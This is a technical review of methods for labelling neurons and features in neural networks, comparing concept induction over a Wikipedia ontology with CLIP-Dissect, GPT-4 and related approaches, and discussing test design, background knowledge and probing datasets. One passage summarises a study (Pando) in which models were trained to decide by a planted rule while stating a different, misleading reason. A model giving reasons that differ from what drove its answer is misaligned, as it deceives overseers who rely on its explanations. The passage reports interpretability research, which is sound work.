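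Because the programs are executable, researchers can substitute their output for the heads' own attention weights and check whether the network still works. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads. On question-answering tests, Hayes and colleagues could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss. This is weaker evidence for GPT-2, because deleting the same heads made almost no difference until about half were gone. Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and on it, replacing heads with programs did better than deleting them at every level in GPT-2 and Llama 3B.

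Free-text labels did badly in a similar test. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used a language model to predict feature activations from written explanations and fed the predictions back into the network. Without a statistical correction, the predictions were too imprecise to replace even 20% of the features without hurting performance. With the correction, the network still performed no better than it did with the layer's entire output set to zero. The main problem was again that the explanations were too broad.

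The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because attention heads may be easier to imitate than features. Many of the successful programs simply direct attention to the first token. The programs also reproduce only which tokens a head attends to, while the original network still supplies the information the head takes from those tokens. Some programs may contain another opaque step, because Hayes and colleagues let them call spaCy, a toolkit that usually analyses grammar with a trained model.

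## Whether a readable method gives a readable explanation

A language model can write a label in a formal pattern that anyone can read, but readers can't see how it got from the unit's activations to that pattern. In 2024, Dalal and colleagues criticised Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models on these grounds. These models make a network base its decisions on named concepts, and they use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to list the names. Dalal and colleagues called the method "somewhat self-defeating" because nobody can explain how it derives its concepts. The same paper raises this objection to CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 as ways of labelling neurons.

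### The argument and the reply

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation of a network is only any good if people can understand how it came about.
2. Nobody can follow how a model such as CLIP or GPT-4 arrives at a label.
3. So a label from such a model doesn't explain the network. It replaces one black box with another.

The conclusion supposedly does not apply to concept induction, because each of its labels "can be traced back to logical reasoning steps" (Dalal et al., 2026).

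Defenders of neural labelling can accept the second premise and reject the first. On their view, the label "crosswalk" is a hypothesis about when a unit is active, and the evidence for it is that new pictures of crosswalks activate the unit and other pictures mostly don't. That evidence is equally good whether the label came from a logic program, a language model or a guess.

Dalal and colleagues' method fits this reply better than it fits their own argument, since they keep or reject ECII's "label hypotheses" after testing them on pictures from Google Images. Google's search engine is also a black box, but this does little harm because anyone can look at a picture and see whether it shows a crosswalk.

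A derivation certifies less than the argument needs. It shows that an expression fits the tags on the probing images, and most of ECII's labels did that almost perfectly but still failed on new pictures. Two neurons from Dalal and colleagues' results show how little the origin of a label reveals about its quality:

| Neuron | Source | Label | Hit rate | Off-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ECII | dishcloth, toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% |
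| 6 | GPT-4 | Kitchen | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| 54 | ECII | skyscraper | 98.7% | 70.4% |
| 54 | GPT-4 | Home Interior | 26.1% | 63.2% |

Anyone can retrace why ECII chose the label "dishcloth, toaster", but the label is wrong because pictures of dishcloths and toasters activate the neuron less often than other pictures do. GPT-4's "Home Interior" is wrong in the same way. Both mistakes showed up in a test that did not use the labels' origins.

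The derivation also makes little use of the network, which only divides the images into activating and non-activating ones. The rest is reasoning about tags and classes, so the logic could be flawless even if the neuron responds to a shiny surface that toasters happen to have, rather than to toasters themselves.

Still, a derivation is useful when a label fails. To find out why "dishcloth, toaster" came first, someone can list the activating images that carry both tags, check whether the tags are right, and see how few images the label rests on. GPT-4's labels leave much less to inspect. It once labelled a set of beauty salons "Public Transport", and Barua and colleagues could only speculate that object tags such as "streetcar" and "tram" had caused the error. Traceability is worth having because it helps people repair a method, but it doesn't make a particular label more credible.

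### When the source of a label matters

The reply depends on how reliably the test rejects bad labels. If some pass, the tendencies of the method that proposed them matter, and language models are known to write labels that are too broad.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) scored several descriptions of SAE units that are active on the tokens starting with a certain letter and on some other tokens. On a sample with equally many tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, rules written by a language model 0.73, and "starts with the letter" only 0.56. The researchers attribute the two higher scores to the sample, which doesn't penalise broad descriptions.

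This effect can be large. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and a label fits all 100 but also 5% of the rest. In a balanced test with 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the label wrongly predicts activity on about five tokens, so about 95% of its predictions of activity are right. In the full text, it wrongly predicts activity on 4,995 tokens, so only about 2% of those predictions are right.

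The most common human test has the same gap, because raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures the correlation between label and activation across all inputs.

Even the crosswalk neuron looks less selective under a harder test. Dalal and colleagues paid people to complete the annotations of 1,050 ADE20K photographs, then measured the off-target rates again. At a threshold of 40% of the neuron's maximum, the rate for "cross_walk" rose from 1.5% on Google pictures to 9.8% on the photographs. Perhaps the Google pictures were too easy, since so many were fetched for labels like "pillow" and "saucepan". The researchers still list the label as confirmed at that threshold, although the test was meant to show that the rate doesn't rise.

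Systematic errors are a more serious problem than random ones, because a test may share them. If 60 of 100 labels are right, an independent test that passes every right label and catches 90% of the wrong ones leaves four wrong labels among the 64 that pass. But if the test shares the labeller's errors on half of the 40 wrong labels, those 20 all pass, along with two of the other 20, which makes 22 wrong labels among 82. More than a quarter of the labels that pass are then wrong, and repeating the test won't reveal this.

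A test can share the labeller's errors, depending on who or what decides where the concept is present. In the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, the common tests all compare a unit's activations with a record of where the concept occurs. That record comes from people in crowd ratings, from an annotated dataset in IoU, and from a language model in simulation. If the same language model writes the label and then judges which passages fit it, a mistake about the subject can affect both steps, and the test can miss it. Using a logic program to propose the labels avoids this problem, as does using a second, unrelated model or a person for one of the two steps.

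LINE shows that researchers can measure how much a shared image generator inflates a labelling method's score. The method uses a generator to help choose labels, and one of its benchmarks uses the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score on that benchmark fell, but the two versions did about equally well on a second check that uses only real photographs. The shared generator had inflated the first score somewhat, and replacing it hadn't made the labels worse.

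An even closer relation between explainer and network can apparently help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe the information in their own features, among other things. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. This suggests that an explainer's opacity doesn't simply pass to its explanations, because if it did, a network that explains itself should be the worst case. However, the correct answers came from existing interpretability techniques, so the study can't show that the explanations are better than those techniques.

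### What an auditor can check afterwards

An auditor usually starts work after the labels have been made and wants to know how much of the labelling can be repeated. This varies a good deal between methods, and the variation doesn't neatly match the division between symbolic and neural methods.

| Source of the label | What the auditor can repeat | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DL-Learner | the deduction behind every score | whether the recorded facts are right |
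| ECII | the ranking, given the images, tags and class hierarchy | whether a better expression lay outside the search |
| LINE | the activation for every saved picture | why the language model proposed each label |
| GPT-4 through OpenAI's service | the test of the finished label | why GPT-4 chose it, and whether it would again |

"Logical reasoning steps" describes only part of what ECII does. ECII uses deduction to establish that a crosswalk is a road feature and that a certain image contains one, but it uses a heuristic search to rank "cross_walk" first. An auditor can rerun all of this and will find no hidden step, though the process doesn't prove that the chosen label is the best one.

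LINE's record is surprisingly useful for a method that uses two neural models. The scores are the network's own activations, so an auditor can run the saved pictures through the network and should get the same numbers. Both models can be downloaded, so nobody can withdraw access to them. But the language model samples its words with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5), so a new run may take a different path and produce a different label.

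The recorded reasons deserve the least trust, because a model's stated reason can differ from whatever produced its answer. *Pando* (2026) trained models to decide by a planted rule and, in one version, to justify their decisions by a different rule with entirely different inputs. For example, a model that decides by whether logging is on may give as its reason that the user has access to tools. These models were trained to mislead, and nothing suggests that LINE's language model misleads. But a reader of the record has no way to tell a real reason from a plausible one, so it is safer to treat the reasons as comments and rely on the scores.

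The company that runs a hosted model can change or withdraw it. Dalal and colleagues used "the most recent version" of GPT-4 without saying which one that was. They acknowledge that its answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of 0, because of how graphics processors calculate. It may be impossible to repeat the labelling years later. The labels are still recorded, though, and anyone who has the original network can test "Home Interior" as easily as before.

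### Which explanations people prefer

Being able to retrace a label is of little use to a reader who can't understand it. In an online experiment, Barua and colleagues compared explanations from ECII, GPT-4 and people. They used 45 pairs of image sets, and each pair contrasted two kinds of scene, such as bakeries and apartment buildings. Each explanation listed seven concepts meant to describe what the first set had and the second lacked.

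For the human lists, three people looked at the photographs and named concepts. The researchers took the concepts that all three had named, then those that two had named, and filled any remaining places at random from the rest. ECII and GPT-4 produced their lists using only the names of the objects in the photographs. ECII's list was its seven highest-scoring concepts.

Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $5 each. Every participant saw 15 of the 45 pairs. For each pair, they answered three questions, each time comparing two of the lists and choosing the one that better described the difference between the two sets of photographs. Five further questions included a list of random words, and the researchers excluded the 35 people who chose the random words more than once. That left 265 participants and 3,975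 choices per comparison.

| Comparison | Chose the first | Chose the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or ECII | 3,282 | 693 | 83% |
| People or GPT-4 | 2,762 | 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 2,514 | 1,461 | 63% |

The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of explanation an ability score $\theta$ such that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

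With ECII fixed at 0, the average score over the 45 pairs was 0.72 for GPT-4 and 1.77 for the human lists. A score of 0.72 corresponds to winning against ECII 67% of the time. All the differences were statistically significant, but GPT-4's score varied widely from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 1.16. GPT-4 beat ECII on 31 pairs, lost on 12 and tied on two. The human lists lost to GPT-4 on eight pairs and to ECII on one.

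The individual lists suggest what people liked. For the bakeries, GPT-4's list included "Bakery Shop", "Pastry Display" and "Bread Shelf", while ECII's was "Basket, Bread, Cake, Ceiling, Floor, Person, Wall". Participants preferred GPT-4's list by 72 to 12, and they also preferred it to the human list, which included "Woman". Everything on ECII's list may well be in the pictures, but a ceiling and a floor hardly distinguish a bakery. For the beauty salons, participants preferred ECII's list to GPT-4's by 66 to 22. ECII's list again had a ceiling, a floor and a wall, but it also had a hair dryer, a mirror and a swivel chair, while GPT-4's contained "Public Transport".

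These results count against the idea that a readable method yields readable labels, at least for ECII. But part of ECII's disadvantage may arise because GPT-4 was instructed to give general classes and scenes, whereas ECII mostly returned names of objects. Barua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking GPT-4 for plain object names too, which would make the comparison fairer.

The experiment also can't settle which labels are right about neurons, because participants compared descriptions of photographs that the researchers had grouped by scene. When someone labels a real unit, the network determines the grouping, which may not correspond to any scene. A preference for GPT-4's lists is therefore no evidence that they are faithful to a network. The label "Home Interior", for example, is easy to understand but was wrong about neuron 54. Barua and colleagues say that faithfulness still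 has to be tested.

Dalal and colleagues later summed up the result by saying that people find GPT-4's concepts more comprehensible. That goes a little beyond the question, which asked how well a list described the pictures. Someone can pick the better of two lists without being able to use it. The study of semantic regexes came closer to measuring comprehension, because its participants had to write phrases that would activate the unit.

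*UNBOX* (2026) also reports a human evaluation of neural labels. Its method uses a language model and an image generator to find out what a classifier's output neurons respond to, from the output probabilities alone. The evaluation found the descriptions accurate and competitive with those of leading methods that have access to the network's internals. This supports the reply to the black-box argument, although output neurons are the easiest units to describe.

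Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the simulation score to SAE features of image models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model then labels and simulates a feature from the captions. The researchers validated this score in a user study and compared it with the measures usually reported for such features, including how sparse they are and how much they overlap. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. So features that score as interpretable on one of these measures may not do so on the others, and people may not find them interpretable either.

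### Understanding a unit without naming it

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) question an assumption behind both symbolic and neural labelling, that people can describe any unit they can understand. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if the person can't say what the difference is.

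In their main test, participants try to pick the odd one out of five 32-token passages. Four passages activate the feature, and the active tokens are marked. The fifth activates other features but not this one, and its marked tokens are chosen at random. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Participants see no labels, so a feature can't fail just because a language model described it badly.

People found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features of a small language model, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the top tenth by activation strength. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, though it mostly rated features as less interpretable than people did.

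Among the label-based scores, fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the active words, correlated with human success at 0.77, while detection, which tests whether a label identifies the right passages, reached only 0.48. Ranking features by detection alone would therefore give a rather different order from ranking them by how well people recognise them, and some understandable features would presumably score badly because they lack a good label.

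One reason for caution is that the human participants were Paulo and Belrose, who know these features much better than most people would. They also met the same feature several times and could learn from earlier rounds, although they shuffled the order to limit this. Finally, the marks in the fifth passage are random, so a player might sometimes pick it out because the marked words look arbitrary, while having only a vague idea of what the other four passages share.

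The players never had to name the features, so they may have thought "units of measurement" each time without writing it down. The experiment shows that researchers can measure interpretability without labels, but it doesn't show that people recognise many features they can't put into words. Showing that would require features for which people reliably find the intruder but every attempt at a label fails.

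A variation on the game gives a better hint that short labels leave something out. This time all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it much more weakly or strongly than the rest. If a feature only registered whether one concept was present, the odd passage should be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. A reader can't tell from a label like "units of measurement" what separates the strong cases from the weak ones.

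Evidence from brains points the other way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) found that, for most of the neurons it studied in macaque visual areas V1 and V4, a plain-language description was enough to generate new images that a model predicted would drive the neuron to the extremes of its normal range. The researchers take this to mean that words can usually express what a single neuron selects for. However, the descriptions concerned the extremes of each neuron's responses, and they mostly named properties already known from decades of experiments, such as oriented edges in V1 and combinations of curvature, texture and colour in V4. Units that respond to properties nobody has named would be a harder test.

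Without labels, an auditor could not search for units by concept. Searching MILAN's labels for words like "face" and "eyes" turned up face-selective neurons. A language model can play the intruder game on thousands of features and pick out the ones that people would probably understand, but somebody then has to look at the examples to find out whether a feature concerns faces, contracts or anything else the auditor is worried about.

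## What each method's background knowledge hides or lacks

An auditor who searches a list of labels for "face" will find a face unit only if the labelling method could have produced that word. Background knowledge is *incomplete* if it lacks the right concept, and *opaque* if nobody can inspect its contents. Opacity makes incompleteness worse because it hides gaps that researchers could usually fill if they knew about them.

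The crosswalk neuron illustrates both problems. When Dalal and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the same network, it labelled this neuron "restaurants". Restaurant pictures activated the neuron 32.1% of the time and other pictures 33.9%, so the label was useless for predicting when the neuron activates. Anyone can quickly check whether the method's word list contains "crosswalk". The list does contain "street", which CLIP-Dissect gave to four other neurons, but nobody can look up why CLIP ranked "restaurants" higher for this one.

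An ontology ought to do better on opacity, because people can read every statement in it.

### Turning Wikipedia into an ontology

In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) describe how they built the hierarchy that Dalal and colleagues use. They downloaded English Wikipedia's database in January 2020 and turned each article into an individual, each category into a class, and each subcategory link into a statement that one class is a kind of another. The article on Albert Einstein, for example, became an individual in the class "American inventors", which is a kind of "Inventors by nationality".

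Wikipedia's categories contain cycles. In DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" each come under the other. To remove such cycles, Sarker and colleagues' program starts at the category "Main topic classifications" and works downwards one level at a time, discarding any link that would lead back to a category higher up the same path. The program therefore keeps the link from whichever category it reaches first, even if that link is wrong. If it reached the Indian category before the Asian one, the hierarchy would imply that everything established in Asia in 1949 was established in India.

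| | With cycles | Without cycles | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2% |
| "Is a kind of" links | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33% |
| Articles | 6,145,050 | 6,079,748 | 1% |
| Links from articles to classes | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51% |

Sarker and colleagues give the losses in the first and last rows as 0.02% and 0.5%, apparently because they forgot to convert fractions into percentages. Neuron labelling doesn't use the articles, so the loss in the last row doesn't affect it. The second row matters more, because a reasoner needs those links to get from "crosswalk" to a more general concept.

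Some of the lost links were surely wrong, but Sarker and colleagues didn't examine them. Instead, they checked 22 of the 1.86 million classes in the finished hierarchy, found that their parents were broadly similar to those of the same-named classes in two other ontologies, and concluded that little information was lost.

They also used ECII to describe the differences between kinds of scene, once with the Wikipedia hierarchy and once with SUMO, an ontology that experts maintain. Wikipedia's average coverage matched or exceeded SUMO's in all five comparisons. But coverage has the weakness described earlier. In the comparison of three outdoor warehouses with 52 indoor ones, an expression true of no picture would score 52/55, or 0.95, while Wikipedia's average was 0.94. In the comparison of four workrooms with 55 warehouses, such an expression would score 0.93, the same as Wikipedia's average.

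### Readable statements that nobody can review

Wikipedia's editors use categories to group related topics as well as to say what kind of thing something is. "German inventors" comes under "Science and technology in Germany", which Sarker and colleagues attribute to the "somewhat messy nature of Wikipedia". "Building" comes under both "Construction" and "Society". A reasoner that treats these links as "is a kind of" will wrongly conclude that a photograph of a building contains a society, even though every step of its deduction is valid and easy to read.

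A person can spot such a mistake at a glance, but reviewing all four million links in the hierarchy, at ten seconds each, would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years. "Fish" alone has 114 direct parents. SUMO has 5,330 such links, which one person could review in about 15 hours, but it has only 4,558 classes.

In practice, an auditor can review only the few links behind a particular label. This is still an advantage over CLIP, which has no links to review, but it doesn't show that the background knowledge as a whole is sound. The auditor would never notice a faulty link that prevents a good label from appearing.

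### Words with several meanings

Dalal and colleagues link an annotator's tag to a class only when the strings are identical. This avoids confusing similar words but does not separate two meanings of one word.

"Sound", one of Sarker and colleagues' 22 matching classes, has the same name in all three sources but apparently a different meaning in each. It is a body of water in SUMO, a kind of document in DBpedia, and a part of "Consciousness" and "Mind" in the Wikipedia hierarchy.

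Many of the neuron labels contain ambiguous words. ECII labelled neuron 36 "tap, crapper" and neuron 49 "footboard, chain". The annotators presumably meant a bathroom tap, but a class called "tap" could equally concern dancing or telephone surveillance, and "chain" could concern shops or mountains. A wrong match leaves the word "tap" unchanged but alters everything the reasoner deduces from it, so the more general labels are affected most.

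The label's ambiguity also matters when it is used as a search term. ECII labelled neuron 17 "stem", and pictures from a Google search for that word activated the neuron 30.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for other pictures. The label may be wrong, or the search may have returned wine glasses and science lessons instead of plants.

Exact matching also misses words that mean the same thing but are spelled differently. In Sen Sarma and colleagues' study of the SUN2012 photographs, one label is "brocoli, cheese". Wikipedia is unlikely to have a category with that spelling, so "brocoli" probably came straight from an annotator's tag. If so, a tag that matches no category can still become a label without using the hierarchy.

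### How many labels are really available

Most of the two million classes in Dalal and colleagues' ontology are unavailable as labels, so their comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words overstates the ontology's advantage. Their pictures connect to the hierarchy only through object tags, so a class can distinguish between pictures only if at least one picture has a tag that belongs to it. No photograph of a kitchen has a tag that belongs to "German inventors", for example. The SUN2012 annotations name a little over 3,800 kinds of object, and the only labels available for that collection are those names and the classes above them, whereas CLIP-Dissect can assign any word on its list.

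The labels for the original network contain only 69 different concepts, and nearly all of them look like annotators' words. Even the odd ones, such as "edifice" and "crapper", are probably synonyms from ADE20K's own object names. Hardly any is clearly a general class from higher in the ontology, like "road feature" in the earlier example, although such labels are the main attraction of reasoning over an ontology.

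Scenes are missing too, because Dalal and colleagues deliberately left the scene categories out of the tags. ECII labelled neuron 59 "manhole, left_arm", and 35.3% of the pictures for that label activated it. GPT-4 received tags from the same activating pictures and produced "Urban Street Scene", a label that no ECII search could have found. Of the pictures for that label, 87.0% activated the neuron.

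A label containing "left_arm" may partly describe how carefully someone annotated the pictures, since most annotators would probably mark only "person" and not label the arms separately.

### What one missing tag can do

Under the open-world reading, it is unknown whether an untagged crosswalk is present. Concept induction uses this reading for its deductions but not for counting negative examples. The coverage score credits a label for a negative $n$ whenever $K \not\models E(n)$, meaning the reasoner can't prove that the label applies. An unrecorded crosswalk therefore raises the label's score just as an absent one would.

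Suppose a neuron responds to crosswalks with cars on them, and an annotator overlooked the crosswalk in picture 3:

| Picture | Activates the neuron? | What it shows | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | crosswalk, car | crosswalk, car |
| 2 | yes | crosswalk, car | crosswalk, car |
| 3 | no | crosswalk, bench | bench |
| 4 | no | car | car |
| 5 | no | bed | bed |

With complete tags, "crosswalk AND car" sorts all five pictures correctly, while "crosswalk" alone scores 4/5 because it gets picture 3 wrong. If picture 3 is missing its crosswalk tag, the reasoner can't prove that it contains a crosswalk, so the picture counts for "crosswalk" instead of against it, and that label also scores 5/5. ECII breaks ties in favour of the shorter label, so it now returns "crosswalk".

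Requiring a proof that the label does *not* apply, written $K \models \neg E(n)$, would leave the method with nothing useful to return. Annotators almost never record that a picture has no crosswalk, so hardly any label could exclude any picture. The method therefore needs some closed-world assumption when it uses ordinary tags, and the quality of its labels depends on how complete those tags are. GPT-4 has the same weakness when it works from object names.

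The assumption is harmless if the facts are complete by construction. Das and Hitzler computed the tags for their music clips from measurements, so a clip without the tag "Loud" is outside the loudest quarter. The image measurements in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* are complete in the same way. However, computing the facts limits the vocabulary to what a program can measure.

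### Word lists and trained models

CLIP-Dissect doesn't need tags, but its usual vocabulary is a list of common English words, chosen regardless of whether they name something that can be photographed. According to *20k most common words in the English language*, the documentation for a copy of the list, the words come from frequency counts in Google's Trillion Word Corpus.

This probably explains why CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 31 of the scene classifier "mississauga", after a city in Canada. The neuron activated for 30.1% of the pictures for this label and 57.2% of other pictures. CLIP-Dissect labelled another neuron "municipal". A list of single words also cannot include "fire hydrant" or "central reservation", which are both among ECII's labels.

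Flaws in a word list are easy to diagnose, but flaws in CLIP are harder to find because OpenAI never published the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it trained the model on. It didn't disclose GPT-4's training data either. Researchers therefore can't check whether a specialist concept appeared in the training data, or how often, and have to infer gaps and biases from the labels.

Dalal and colleagues' results show signs of such a bias. CLIP-Dissect labelled seven of the neurons "restaurants", although restaurants were not among the ten kinds of scene the network had learned to recognise. For six of the seven, restaurant pictures activated the neuron less often than other pictures did. This repeated mislabelling looks like a systematic preference rather than random error. It could come from CLIP, from the word list or from the way the researchers set up the method. They could easily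 test the word list by rerunning CLIP-Dissect with ECII's labels as its vocabulary, but they have no comparable way to examine CLIP.

Specialist subjects are harder still. Where CLIP lacks enough knowledge of a field, Oikarinen and Weng suggest replacing it with a similar model trained for that field. But even an expert vocabulary can omit the concept a neuron responds to. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a pneumonia detector with a neuron that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings on its X-rays. The example is realistic, since *Understanding Contextual Bias* cites earlier work in which networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital had produced a chest X-ray, and this information influenced their pneumonia predictions. A vocabulary of medical findings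 has no word for a hospital's markings, so the neuron would get the name of whichever disease is most common at that hospital.

### Different pictures, different labels

The probing dataset is also background knowledge, although researchers seldom describe it that way. In Oikarinen and Weng's own tests, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95.0% of an ImageNet classifier's output neurons correctly with probing images from ImageNet, 70.5% with images from Broden, and 46.2% with images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The network, the vocabulary and CLIP were the same each time.

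In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the hidden neurons of a scene classifier, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, another annotated collection. Both are parts of Broden, so researchers normally use them together. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels between the two runs.

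| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

The labels for neurons 9 and 435 are compatible, and airplanes often stand on runways. Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, which have little in common. But Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that such neurons are polysemantic, because the label from one dataset usually scores below 0.04 on the other.

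That evidence is weaker than it looks, because IoU scores tend to be lower for rare concepts. Network Dissection makes every unit active at 0.5% of all locations. If horses cover only 0.01% of the locations in a dataset, the label "horse" can score at most 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, even if the unit is active on every horse. The two datasets also differ in how common each concept is. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Some of the 60 neurons may well respond to two concepts and get labelled with whichever one the dataset has pictures of.

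The effect extends beyond single neurons. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each dataset to find the direction in the network's activations that best detects the concept. The directions worked well on the datasets used to find them, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

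One recommendation is to probe a network with images that resemble its training data. Dalal and colleagues did this by training and probing their network on ADE20K. This is sensible for describing what a unit normally does, but an auditor may be more interested in what the unit does on unusual inputs, and a single familiar dataset is the wrong choice for that.

### How many pictures are enough

Yan and colleagues approach the problem mathematically. They point out that labelling a neuron is roughly machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron. A label can therefore overfit the probing images just as a network can overfit its training data, and similar guarantees apply. If the score is accuracy, $n$ is the number of images drawn at random and $|C|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then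 with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every score is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the value it would have with unlimited images from the same source. With 1,370 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.070 for 20,000 words and 0.081 for two million classes. A vocabulary a hundred times larger barely widens it. The number of images matters far more, and reducing the margin to 0.01 for two million classes would take about 91,000 of them.

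For the crosswalk neuron, ECII's third choice, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, compared with 0.994 for "cross_walk". The formula gives the worst-case error, and real errors are usually much smaller, but a worst-case guarantee can't justify choosing one of these labels over the other.

Rare concepts need even more data under most other scores. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy stabilized faster than the other scores, both for a common concept and for one present in only 0.1% of the images. This stability isn't a good reason to use accuracy, because it barely distinguished a fairly good match from a very poor one. The common concept had an IoU of 0.43 with the simulated neuron and an accuracy of 0.960, while the rare concept had an IoU of 0.018 and an accuracy of 0.951.

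Yan and colleagues propose a *bootstrap*. They repeatedly draw a new set of images from the probing dataset, label the neuron each time, and report a set of candidate labels with a guaranteed probability of containing the right concept. An auditor who sees both "crosswalk" and "bushes" in the set knows that the data can't show which is right. But if the dataset contains no horses, no sample from it will either, so the bootstrap wouldn't reveal the disagreement over neuron 239. It also can't find a concept outside the vocabulary.

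### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some gaps would remain even with perfect annotations and a complete vocabulary, because most methods look only at inputs that activate a unit. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neuron can also encode a concept's absence, which it defines as the neuron's activation falling when the concept is added to an input.

This needs only a negative weight and something else to activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that helps recognise Irish setters might compute $2s - 3p$, where $s$ is the strength of setter features in a picture and $p$ is the strength of features of the Sussex spaniel, a similar dog. The network then replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do.

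| Picture | $s$ | $p$ | $2s - 3p$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a setter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a setter beside a spaniel | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a spaniel | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| a sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most activating pictures all show setters, so nearly any method would choose "Irish setter" and miss the role of spaniels. The non-activating pictures don't help much either, because the spaniel and the sofa differ only before the network removes negative values and have the same activation afterwards. Only a picture like the one in the second row could reveal the condition, and a dataset may not contain one.

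Hesse and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patches came from the images with the lowest values before the cut-off, from the most activating images, or from random ones.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
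| most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches removed 68% of the activation in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for random patches. The effect was similar but smaller in a vision transformer. The definition is broad, and almost any neuron with negative weights will have some pattern that suppresses it. For labelling, it matters more whether that pattern is a recognisable concept. It is in the three examples Hesse and colleagues show, where neurons important for one class are suppressed by features of a closely related one. For example, Leonberger features suppress neurons important for Border collies. They report seeing the same thing in other neurons but didn't count how often.

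Compositional labels with NOT don't fill this gap, because NOT describes where a unit is active rather than what suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues also pasted in patches of the concepts that Mu and Andreas' method had negated, and these lowered the activation no more than random patches did. The formulas may still be correct, since a blue patch in the corner doesn't change which places in the rest of the picture match "water AND NOT blue".

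A method that overlooks a network's use of a concept's absence can miss a serious fault. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. Accuracy on pictures without patches was 77%, which seemed to show that the correction had worked. But the network had still learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when patches were added beside them. Extending the correction to absences raised this recognition rate to 43%, and accuracy on pictures without patches to 81%.

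### Image search as background knowledge

Concept induction also relies on Google Images, a source that nobody has examined. To confirm each label, Dalal and colleagues use a browser extension to save up to 200 of the first image results for it. Google's choice and ranking of these pictures is as opaque as anything in CLIP, and the results change over time. So even though a label such as "cross_walk" comes from a readable ontology, whether it is confirmed depends on which pictures Google returns.

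The earlier defence of this test, that people can look at the pictures, depends on someone doing so, and Dalal and colleagues don't seem to have removed unsuitable ones. One of their crosswalk pictures shows mostly sky, with only a sign to suggest a crossing. The neuron wasn't active on it, so the picture counted against the label.

The search also determines the off-target rate, because the off-target pictures for one neuron are those that Google returned for all the other labels. Neuron 43 was active on 85.0% of its off-target pictures with ECII's labels, 61.9% with CLIP-Dissect's and 57.9% with GPT-4's. Only the pictures changed, and they differ a good deal between ECII and GPT-4, because many of ECII's other labels name household objects and many of GPT-4's name whole scenes. An off-target rate is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of pictures, and rates from different methods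 aren't directly comparable.

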